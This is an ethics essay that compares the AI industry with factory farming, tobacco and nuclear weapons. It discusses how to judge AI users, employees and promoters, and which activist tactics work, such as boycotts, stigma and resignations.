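Ordinary judgements still have some value as evidence, although a majority can be wrong about what is permissible, and most people who eat meat have a reason to hope that eating it is permissible. If people with opposite interests agree about a case, a philosopher who disagrees needs a good argument. The judgement that the cleaner does nothing wrong would be better evidence if it came from people who detest the company, since they have nothing to gain by excusing her.

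## How far the AI industry resembles factory farming

A vegan who thinks factory farming is an atrocity may still have dinner with a brother who orders the chicken. She would probably be more upset if he took a job running the sheds, or wrote a newspaper column defending them. Some critics of AI companies want to carry this pattern of judgement over to AI. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

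1. Factory farming is a grave wrong.
2. We rightly judge its customers, workers and promoters differently.
3. The AI industry is like factory farming in the respects that matter.
4. So we should judge the customers, workers and promoters of AI in the same graded way.

People with very different moral views can accept premise 1. *The common sense view on meat* argues that accepting it requires only the belief that nobody should inflict terrible suffering for a small personal benefit, and mentions a devout Catholic who condemns factory farms as firmly as any utilitarian.

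Premise 2 is weaker. Many people judge meat-eaters leniently because they don't think eating meat is very bad, so their leniency doesn't show how to judge people involved in an industry that *is* very bad. The vegan's attitude is better evidence, since she accepts premise 1 and still judges her brother differently from the man who runs the sheds.

Other critics use the analogy for the opposite purpose. They accept premises 1 and 3, but hold that everyone who takes part in a grave wrong deserves condemnation. The satire *A Modest Proposal* uses the analogy against would-be reformers of AI companies, and *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* makes no exception for safety researchers. In the discussion of Soares's *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* (2025), one participant wanted to stigmatise everyone who leads the AI industry, works in it, funds it, lobbies for it or defends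 it on social media. Even that list leaves out ordinary customers, unless paying for a $20 monthly subscription counts as funding.

Both uses of the analogy need premise 3, and the two industries differ in at least six ways.

### Harm now and harm later

A caged hen is suffering today, whereas the catastrophe that the teacher fears may never happen, so participating in AI seems better than participating in factory farming. If Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance is right, the catastrophe probably won't happen and the teacher will have contributed only to a chatbot.

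The reply, again, is that imposing a risk can itself be a wrong. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save you five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1 per cent chance of killing you and your family. If the driver jumped without asking and landed safely, you would still be right to be furious.

Häggström also warns that small risks accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If companies accepted that risk separately for each new model, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th. Yet anyone who predicted before each release that it would be fine would have a 98 per cent chance of being right each time.

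The teacher's chatbot subscription might fund something dangerous even if the chatbot turns out to be a technical dead end, because a company can spend its income from one kind of system on developing another. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader objects to comparing AI with climate change, arguing that present and future warming are the same process but narrow AI need not lead to superintelligence. That difference would matter a great deal if the teacher's money supported only the chatbot.

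### Victims who are also participants

Factory farming harms animals, not the people who buy its products, whereas an AI engineer who helps to cause human extinction dies in it, along with her children. She therefore isn't sacrificing others for her own comfort in the way that a meat-eater is, which seems to count in her favour.

AI developers share the danger they create, but this excuses them less than one might hope, because sharing a danger doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on others. Drunk drivers, for example, endanger themselves as well as other people. Self-interest also doesn't guarantee caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

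Unlike hens, the human victims could also be asked for their consent. Häggström doesn't think the medical rule of informed consent can apply unchanged, because giving everyone a veto would let one objector stop any large project, while without a veto people couldn't opt out. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In this respect the AI companies look worse than the farmers, since they are going ahead without the consent of people who could give or refuse it.

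### Disagreement about the facts

People who defend caged eggs usually accept that the cages exist but deny that a hen's suffering matters very much. With AI, well-informed people disagree about whether there is any danger of extinction. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent and create an existential risk on their own (Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*).

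This difference makes many participants in AI less blameworthy. It does less to show that they are acting rightly, because an uncertain danger may still be real. In the discussion of *A case for courage*, someone pointed out that practically no respected doctors worry about witches' curses, while practically all climate scientists worry about carbon dioxide. AI researchers' level of concern about AI is somewhere in between, which is enough reason to take the danger seriously. Even a well-known sceptic mentioned in the same discussion was thought to put the risk at around 1 per cent.

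Like Drake's defence of AI staff, the excuse covers only people who share the doubt. Newport himself has told readers that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence should make them angry.

### Would faster AI save people from ageing?

The teacher's chatbot saves her an hour a week, which is probably worth more than having chicken for dinner instead of a good plate of lentils. But the largest benefit anyone claims for AI is that superintelligence might cure ageing, which would help the same people the industry might harm. Nobody claims that factory farming will eventually benefit chickens.

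In the discussion of Soares's post, habryka considered what follows if only people alive today matter. Most of them will die of ageing or illness anyway. habryka obtained estimates from ChatGPT that 8 per cent will be dead within 10 years, 25 per cent within 20, 49 per cent within 30 and 86 per cent within 50. If safe superintelligence took 50 years, it would arrive too late for about 7 billion people. Building it at once, with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, would then save more people alive today, on average, than waiting.

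habryka thought it unreasonable to ignore future people and wanted to show how much depends on counting them. Those who ignore them tend to hold that we should slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. The figure is easy to reconstruct. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 per cent of everyone alive.

habryka objected that a society which kept accepting a 1 per cent risk each year in exchange for speed would probably destroy itself within a century. The chance would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Another participant replied that people wouldn't have to go on making this bargain. Once superintelligence had arrived safely, few choices of the kind would remain. He or she added that even the one-point rule would justify far more caution than the world is likely to show, including perhaps ten years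 of using AI no more capable than top human experts before building anything far beyond them.

That seems right, and a real proposal shows why. The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Suppose it would otherwise arrive in 2030 and immediately end death. During the ten years of delay, 620 million people would die, about 8 per cent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points, say from 25 per cent to below 17, or from Hubinger's 10 per cent to below 2. That is a demanding test, but it assumes that AI would end death immediately, and it gives no weight to anyone born later.

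The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed case for speed. Building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues, than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model gives people 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if they survive its launch. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction, x, satisfies

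(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually between zero and several years, but it is longer if the risk starts high and falls slowly. He often favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it. The old, the sick and the poor gain most from speed, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. He adds that these results alone don't imply a particular policy.

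One reader objected that the simple model would also approve of killing 97 per cent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, even though it is better than Bostrom's gamble in one way, because it leaves somebody alive to have children. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, that such a rise doesn't make the risk acceptable, and that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance.

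In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises the paper for leaving out future generations, saying nothing about consent and misjudging what people want. He thinks that if you offered ordinary people a thousand years of life in return for accepting even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, most would think you were crazy. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree to such a risk first.

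Critics also questioned whether AI was the right route to longer life. One said the industry was spending about $200 billion a year while longevity research received less than $10 billion, and suggested spending the $200 billion on longevity directly, with almost no risk of extinction. habryka guessed that AI would still do better, because people aren't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither had much evidence, but the critic was right that "build it or die" ignores the option of funding longevity research directly.

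If Bostrom is right, an AI engineer is more like a surgeon than a slaughterhouse worker, and this difference favours the AI industry most. But surgeons need the patient's consent. And if the teacher's $24 a year brings a cure for ageing slightly closer, it also brings the danger slightly closer, so she still needs a view about which matters more.

### Fewer firms and stranger jobs

Raising and killing tens of billions of animals a year takes many farms and workers, while a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A typical researcher at one of those companies therefore has a larger share in the outcome than a typical farmhand. If the AI industry is gravely harmful, that larger share makes working in it worse.

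Working at an AI company might also give the researcher more influence for good. *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* rejects this, arguing that one recruit can't change a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and a race to win, and that the company will change the recruit. A recruit too weak to improve the company could still make it more harmful, because it is much easier to help a company do what it already wants than to change its direction.

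Jobs vary more in AI than in factory farming. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* points out that some AI roles are aimed directly at reducing the risk. A poultry company may employ someone to check on welfare, but hardly anyone takes a job in a poultry shed to research how to abolish such sheds. The comparison fails here, but the wider range of AI jobs supports the graded conclusion.

### A harmless version

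The programmer Jacob Kaplan-Moss, who eats meat, thinks most of the environmental and social damage from meat comes from how we have chosen to produce it. Tucker-Davis, who opposes factory farming, tells people who hope for farms where animals have good lives that a factory farm exists to maximise output at the lowest cost. On that view, a farm that gave its hens good lives would no longer be a factory farm. Both can agree that there is a kinder way to raise chickens, though someone who objects to killing them would still consider it harmful.

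AI may be in a better position than factory farming. David Wood argues that restricted systems that lack the features that make superintelligence dangerous could deliver the economic and humanitarian benefits leaders hope for. If Hubinger is right that the risk from existing models is low, the teacher already has a nearly harmless product.

If the benefits of chatbots don't require the danger, the companies that create the danger have less excuse. But the teacher can't avoid supporting those companies as easily as someone who dislikes cages can buy eggs from another farmer. She would need a company that sold her a good chatbot and promised to build nothing more powerful, and the frontier companies are in business to build more powerful models.

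### Whether AI has substitutes

In the argument over the Unslop contest, DanielW cited divestment from fossil fuels as a model for AI. Another participant replied that divestment had worked only because solar panels and batteries became cheap in the 2010s. In this participant's view, investors gave up fossil fuels at about the time they could do so without losing money, so divestment itself changed almost nothing. The participant added that AI has no substitute, so a boycott would fail without government action.

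DanielW thought this reversed cause and effect, or at least left out half of the causes. When investors turn against coal, more money goes into alternatives, which become cheaper and draw still more money away from coal. He also argued that AI does have substitutes. Companies use it in place of specialised software, personnel staff and interns who reviewed documents, so they could presumably go back to those.

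Each is right about a different kind of buyer. The teacher's subscription is harder to justify because she has an obvious substitute: she planned lessons for years without a chatbot. A small firm whose competitors all use AI may have no affordable substitute. But DanielW's feedback depends on an alternative that improves as people spend money on it, as lentils and solar panels do. If the teacher goes back to her textbooks, the $240 a year she saves does nothing to make a safer chatbot cheaper. Her money could do that only if somebody sold the kind of restricted AI that Wood has in mind.

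### Coal, tobacco and the bomb

Coal resembles AI in three ways that farming doesn't: its users get something of great value, they are among the people it endangers, and much of the harm lies ahead. People who take coal as their guide will tend to tolerate ordinary use, object to expansion and look to governments for a remedy. But burning coal does the damage directly, whereas planning a lesson with a chatbot does not make extinction more likely, except through what the company does with the money and the usage figures. Buying chicken is a closer comparison on this point, because the bird on the shelf is already dead and what matters is whether the purchase pays for the next one.

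The tobacco industry's main victims are its customers, unlike factory farming's, so campaigners pity smokers and direct their anger at the manufacturers and advertisers. The participants who argued over whether AI staff have worse characters than tobacco staff were comparing employees, and the analogy has some force there. It is a poor guide to endorsement, because recommending cigarettes is wrong chiefly for what they do to the person who takes the advice, whereas the teacher's readers will probably get decent lesson plans.

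Work on nuclear weapons is the closest parallel to what AI researchers do. Häggström writes that before the first test in 1945, physicists investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on their analysis ended by calling further work "highly desirable". He compares this to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but added that the risks needed further research. The people in charge went ahead with both the test and GPT-4.

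The atmosphere didn't ignite, but the experts were less lucky with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes how the hydrogen bomb, designed to yield 6 megatons, yielded 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also suggests a remedy, since treaties and public revulsion have helped limit their spread. AI would be harder to control this way. A comment on Astral Codex Ten calls nuclear weapons the "easy" case, because instruments on the other side of the world can detect a test. The comparison doesn't help the teacher, because consumers don't pay subscriptions for nuclear weapons.

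Analogies with whole industries can also hide differences between the people in them. After someone in the discussion of Soares's post compared AI staff with Adolf Eichmann, another participant proposed two less inflammatory comparisons. Thomas Midgley insisted that his leaded petrol was safe even when shown evidence that it wasn't. Edward Teller, as the participant saw him, was simply fascinated by the engineering of ever larger hydrogen bombs. One company could employ both types. Evidence might change the mind of someone like Midgley, if he could be persuaded to look at it, but someone like Teller may already accept the evidence and carry on anyway.

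A good analogy for judging someone has to match both how that person's act leads to harm and what they would give up by stopping. By that test, factory farming is the best analogy for the teacher's subscription, while the bomb is a better one for the researchers' work. If Anthropic showed that subscriptions only covered the cost of running the chatbot and did nothing to attract investors, the comparison with buying chicken would be much weaker, but the comparison between its researchers and the bomb-makers would be unaffected.

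## What activists should ask of users, employees and promoters

Suppose the teacher's friend trains Anthropic's largest models, and the comparison with the bomb-makers is fair, so the work is seriously wrong. The teacher still has to decide whether to say so. If she denounces her friend on the forum, the friend may resign, or may stop speaking to her and stay at Anthropic among people who never raise the subject.

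Condemning someone has effects of its own, so it needs its own justification. Campaigners should condemn a person publicly only if the person deserves it and it is likely to do some good. Condemning a wrong act may be pointless if nobody will listen. Jeering at Anthropic's cleaners might make its offices harder to staff, but a cleaner who would lose her flat if she quit has done nothing wrong and doesn't deserve it. Someone who thinks it is wrong to subscribe to a chatbot can keep quiet around subscribers, though she shouldn't tell them it is fine.

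### Three policies

Activists could condemn everyone who takes part in a harmful industry. This policy is easy to explain, and campaigners don't have to decide which jobs are bad enough to condemn. But it turns a great many people into opponents. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026).

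Campaigners can instead condemn people in proportion to their complicity. They might criticise the senior engineer and the celebrity who advertises the chatbot, and say little about the office cleaner or the teacher who subscribes. This is fairer, but campaigners have to know something about each person, and those they criticise can always point to someone worse.

Activists can instead target companies and governments and leave individuals alone. Executives and legislators can change what an industry does in ways an individual can't. But companies need staff, customers and admirers, and this approach lets them recruit all three without opposition.

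### Abolition and reform

The animal movement has argued for decades about how much to demand. Gary Francione, who objected to the praise for Whole Foods, is the best-known *abolitionist*. He considers veganism the least that anyone who takes animals seriously should do, and he opposes campaigns for better cages. In *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), written with the political theorist Robert Garner, Francione argues that because the law treats animals as property, their owners will accept only reforms that cost them little. He also argues that campaigns over cage sizes take time away from persuading people to become vegan. Garner defends reform on the grounds that most people won't become vegan soon and caged hens need help now.

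Francione's demand is absolute, but he isn't committed to the harshest policy on blame, because he relies on peaceful education and activists can ask everyone to give up eggs without despising those who refuse.

Activists can seek reforms in AI as they do in farming. If outside testing cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 9, it would prevent 80 million expected deaths even if companies kept building larger models. But a safety promise may do nothing until a company is about to train a dangerous model, and the company can drop it just before then. By contrast, welfare reforms help hens every day they are in force, so hens benefit even if the farmer later goes back to cages. Reformers therefore have more reason in AI than in farming to ask for laws, or for commitments that a company can't easily abandon.

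### What the cage-free campaigns did

From about 2015, animal groups pressed supermarkets, restaurant chains and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The share of American laying hens kept without cages rose from under 10 per cent to about 40 per cent in 2024. In a flock of roughly 300 million, that is an increase of about 90 million hens. The campaigns were not the only cause, because several states, including California, also banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.

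Saulius Šimčikas (2019), of the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that corporate campaigns for hens and meat chickens had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent. The affected birds lived in better conditions, though still not good ones. Suppose again that going cage-free halves a hen's suffering. At the low end of the estimate, a dollar then prevented as much suffering as sparing 4.5 hens a year in a cage. An average American eats about as many eggs in a year as one hen lays, so giving up eggs for a year spares roughly one hen. On these figures, a campaigner who raised fifty dollars in an afternoon did far more good than she would by persuading a friend to give up eggs.

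The campaigners had the advantage of asking egg buyers for something specific, with a deadline, that added little to costs. A restaurant could agree and still serve eggs. Asking OpenAI to stop training larger models is more like asking a company to give up its main business.

The closest AI equivalent would be a campaign aimed at large customers. A school could refuse to buy chatbot accounts from any company that doesn't let outsiders test its models before release. The teacher may have more influence by proposing this to her head teacher than by cancelling her own subscription. Nobody has shown that such a campaign would work, and a company could comply by allowing only a cursory test, much as a farmer can get rid of cages but still overcrowd the shed.

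### Asking for less and asking for none

Gregg Sparkman and colleagues compared the two requests in *Cut Back or Give It Up?* (2021). More than 2,000 Americans read an opinion piece in favor of eating less meat, one in favor of giving it up, or one on another subject, and later reported what they had eaten. Both appeals reduced the amount of meat people reported eating, and neither clearly did better. The participants may have under-reported how much meat they ate, since they could tell the appeals were meant to discourage it.

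Persuasion of either kind seems to achieve little. In *Meaningfully Reducing Consumption of Meat and Animal Products Is an Unsolved Problem* (2025), Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur pooled 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, which is very small.

A vegan writer argues in *Why you shouldn’t eat meat if you hate factory farming* that such comparisons undervalue the stricter request, because vegans convert other people. If each vegan converts 0.6 others over a lifetime, and each of those converts 0.6 more, the total is

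0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1.5

extra vegans for each original one. The writer guessed the 0.6, partly from having helped to convert three people. He or she also thinks "I'm vegan" is easier to explain at dinner than a list of permitted meats, and easier to stick to. The essay itself reports that 84 per cent of vegans give up, which one reader, who grew up raising animals, took as evidence that the request is too hard. Even so, the writer is right that campaigners should count converts of converts, and a diet experiment lasting a few months can't do that.

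Asking subscribers to use AI less doesn't reduce the company's income. Someone who eats half as much chicken pays for half as much, but a teacher who uses her $20-a-month Claude subscription half as often still pays $20, and Anthropic saves on computing. A campaigner who wants to reduce Anthropic's income has to ask her to cancel or move to the free version.

### Whether radicals help moderates

A group that condemns everyone might make a group that condemns only executives look more reasonable, or it might discredit both. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical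 tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.

A radical agenda didn't have this effect. Campaigners who say that everyone who uses a chatbot is complicit have a radical message but ordinary tactics, so the study gives little reason to expect that they will help the moderates. The study doesn't justify smashing windows either. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which more extreme protests lowered support for the movements that used them. Both papers measured reactions to descriptions of protests, so neither shows what happens to a movement over several years. Moderates also benefit only if the public can tell the groups apart, and most people have probably never heard of any of the AI groups.

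### Campaigns aimed at users

The strictest request to users is *AI veganism*, or refusing to use AI in protest at its harms. *Should we pursue AI Veganism or harness AI for animal freedom?* describes it from the point of view of Ethical Globe, a vegan organisation that lost subscribers for discussing AI at all. AI is harder to avoid than cheese or leather, because even someone who has never opened ChatGPT relies on it to filter email, detect bank fraud and navigate. Ethical Globe therefore borrows the vegan rule of avoiding exploitation "as far as is possible and practicable". Under that rule, a campaign group might ban AI from writing its leaflets but use it for captions.

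Marcus avoids much of this difficulty by calling for a boycott of only generative AI. He doesn't object to search engines or route planners, which he considers reliable because they don't depend on language models. He describes the boycott as a last resort because he has lost faith in the American government, and he thinks it should end if the companies reform. A company has more reason to respond to a boycott with conditions than to people who will never be its customers.

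The QuitGPT boycott asked for much less. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026) reports that the campaign began gaining support in early February 2026 and urged people to cancel ChatGPT, delete the app and switch to another chatbot. It grew after 27 February, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted a contract within hours. Euronews (2026) reports that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting everyone at risk for profit. OpenAI's chief executive said the contract contained technical safeguards against abuse.

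QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million actions by early March and 2.5 million soon afterwards. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the claim had reached four million by June. *Raving Against the Machine*, an article based on an interview with the organisers, describes this as four million people cancelling their subscriptions. But only one of the several boxes on the pledge form was for cancelling, and the counter seems to have included everyone who ticked any of them, so we can't tell from the total how many people cancelled. If one in ten of the four million had been paying $240 a year and stopped, OpenAI lost $96 million a year. Even four million people would be less than half of one per cent of its weekly users.

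*The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (Bhargava, 2026) quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, who thinks boycotts work when they are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. QuitGPT met all these conditions, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. But most of the alternatives were products of other frontier companies. If Anthropic were 20 per cent less dangerous per dollar than OpenAI, moving a subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic would reduce the danger only a fifth as much as cancelling it and buying nothing. That is a poor result for so much organising if the worry is extinction, but a better one for someone who objects to autonomous weapons, because switching rewards the company that refused the contract.

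Dash (2026), in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI*, argues that shaming users rarely stops them from using AI and "just makes them quieter about it". Miller (2026), in *Shame Is Priced In*, agrees and thinks people change when someone makes them a better offer. Neither gives figures, though the small effects of appeals about meat suggest they may be right. Making users quieter would still achieve something. If the teacher is too embarrassed to recommend Claude on the forum, Anthropic keeps her $240 but loses the five subscribers her post might have brought. But shame may also make other people who use chatbots as she does too embarrassed to discuss the danger.

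### The job board and the party

In July 2024 a member of the team that runs LessWrong asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board, partly because of non-disparagement agreements like the one Kokotajlo refused to sign. One supporter wanted to go further and stigmatise all work in the industry, to cut its funding and make the jobs embarrassing instead of cool. On this view, listing even a few safety jobs weakens the message, because people can't easily treat a company as disgraceful while helping it recruit.

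The person who ran the 80,000 Hours job board replied that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the company. After the news about the agreements, the board had cut its OpenAI listings to security jobs and direct safety work, which is an example of condemnation by degree. 80,000 Hours was right that one can recommend a job without recommending the employer, but readers who trust its judgement will probably think somewhat better of an employer it lists.

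A year earlier, the same community had argued about criticizing individuals. Eevee (2023) wrote *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* ("EAs" are effective altruists) after overhearing someone at a party jokingly accuse a friend of selling out. Eevee asked people not to judge one another's careers unless invited, since outsiders seldom know why someone took a job. After many readers objected, Eevee explained that the post was meant to protect people who work on safety, not those who make models more capable.

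The replies were mostly hostile. One reader said he would certainly give unsolicited advice to a friend who planned to drive drunk. Another, Jeff Kaufman, asked whether people should stay silent if he took a job breeding chickens that need less feed, to make meat affordable for more people. habryka said a career should affect someone's standing in a community devoted to doing good, and that he would respect people less for making models more capable without a very good reason. He also wanted critics to talk to the person honestly and not "be a dick about it".

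habryka added a problem for anyone who exempts safety staff. A company can call a job "AI safety" when its main result is a more profitable model, and he thought worse of people who knowingly used the label that way.

The best argument for speaking up came from a reader called levin, who pointed out that critics learn something from the answer. An employee who has thought about the danger can explain why the job is worth doing, and one who hasn't may start thinking about it. Another participant asked an Anthropic developer at a party how likely he thought doom was. The developer, who worked on making models more capable, said 50 per cent and didn't seem to have thought much about safety. The participant learned this by asking politely, and probably wouldn't have learned it by insulting him.

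### Making the jobs shameful

The economic case for stigmatizing AI work is that it makes hiring more expensive. Schneider and colleagues found that employers pay more for work that people consider immoral, so a campaign that persuades more people that AI work is immoral should raise wages.

If stigma forces a frontier AI company to pay its engineers more, the extra cost may be trivial. Paying 1,000 engineers 5 per cent more than a usual salary of $500,000 would cost an extra $25 million a year. *AISN #86*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A 5 per cent rise in wages would hurt a poultry company with thin margins far more. Stigma could slow AI substantially only by keeping away the few researchers whom money can't replace. They have the most choice about where to work, so they may be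 the easiest to put off.

The case against stigmatizing employees is that it may drive out those most likely to refuse harmful work. Suppose a company has a team of 100, of whom 20 would refuse to help release a model they thought dangerous. Ten people leave because of the stigma, and eight of them come from those 20, because people with scruples mind more about being accused of harm. If the company replaces all ten with people who wouldn't refuse, only 12 of the team still would, and the company builds models as fast as before.

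Shunning employees also discourages those who could warn the public. After the dismissals at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's safety committees, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that those who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". An employee who is thinking of speaking out needs people outside the company who will listen. Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he backed Coxon's warning, in a post that more than 28 million people viewed by Marcus's count. He would have been much less persuasive without inside knowledge.

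Animal campaigners have depended less on the goodwill of staff, because they can send an investigator with a hidden camera to work in a chicken shed for a few weeks. Outsiders can't get jobs training frontier models as easily, so AI campaigners need insiders who change their minds.

Activists shouldn't count on many sympathetic employees to change a company from within. One campaigner, who had considered placing sympathisers in government wildlife agencies but decided against it, guessed that at most one in ten safety-minded researchers who joined an AI company would make the difference they hoped to, and that the rest would come to share the company's outlook or make their friends less willing to oppose it. Someone replied that many people who went into finance to give money away had kept their values. Neither had data, and finance may be a poor comparison because banks don't ask their staff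 to believe that the work is saving the world.

Critics can ask employees to leave without shaming them. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, did so in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He said he wasn't judging those who stayed and admitted that he had once avoided facing the dangers of his own work. He also invited them to work with groups such as LawZero, his non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. For an engineer reading the letter, having another place to work may matter more than Bengio's opinion of her conduct.

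Others ask staff to leave loudly. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, explains that SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness": those who think their company is recklessly endangering the world should resign at once and tell governments and the press why. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it, preferring to let careful companies build a lead that they could spend on safety. Buterin replied that this amounts to the same plan as that of people who simply want their own side to win. The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sided with Alexander, because companies further behind would catch up and take more risks. (A company that was hiring engineers sponsored his post, though he said his views were independent of it.)

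Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on those who stay and argues that resigning while raising the alarm works. Coxon's case supports the second claim, at least as far as getting attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public concern surged in the days after Coxon's post and that the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. But a hundredth resignation will attract less notice than the first, and by then there may be few people left inside to confirm what those who left say.

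Staff can also press for change without resigning. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its frontier training and move its researchers to alignment and products, then resume if its rivals don't stop too. Employees who asked for this together would keep their access and their salaries, and their employer couldn't replace them all in a week. They would need to agree in advance what counts as a rival stopping, because a company that wants to resume will be tempted to conclude that its rivals haven't stopped.

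### Leaving individuals out of it

*The MisAnthropic Statement* criticises one company and asks nothing of its customers or staff. It mentions employees only as one of the groups, along with investors and the public, that Anthropic tries to win over by presenting itself as safe. This narrow focus helps explain why such a mixed group signed it. Kutz signed, although under his theory Anthropic's employees are accountable for what they do together. The leaders of several PauseAI groups also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, who might have found it awkward to sign a statement condemning everyone who has built a frontier model.

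More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, but Anthropic went public the day after it appeared and broke the record for initial public offerings. A statement with no specific demand is easy to sign and easy for its target to withstand. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), made a more specific demand. He wasn't sure whether it could be right to build superintelligence so as to do it more safely than others would, but he was sure that anyone who tries must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. The company's leaders could be failing in that duty even if every junior researcher had a good reason to work there.

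The organisers of QuitGPT have also turned from consumers to politicians. Their campaign *Bleeding the Future* has brought together more than 50 groups to ask candidates to reject money from Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaign accuses the fund of trying to destroy AI regulation. Like a cage-free pledge, the request is specific, and most candidates would give up little by agreeing to it. It is harder to enforce than a cage-free pledge, because American law lets such a fund buy advertisements for a candidate who never asked for them.
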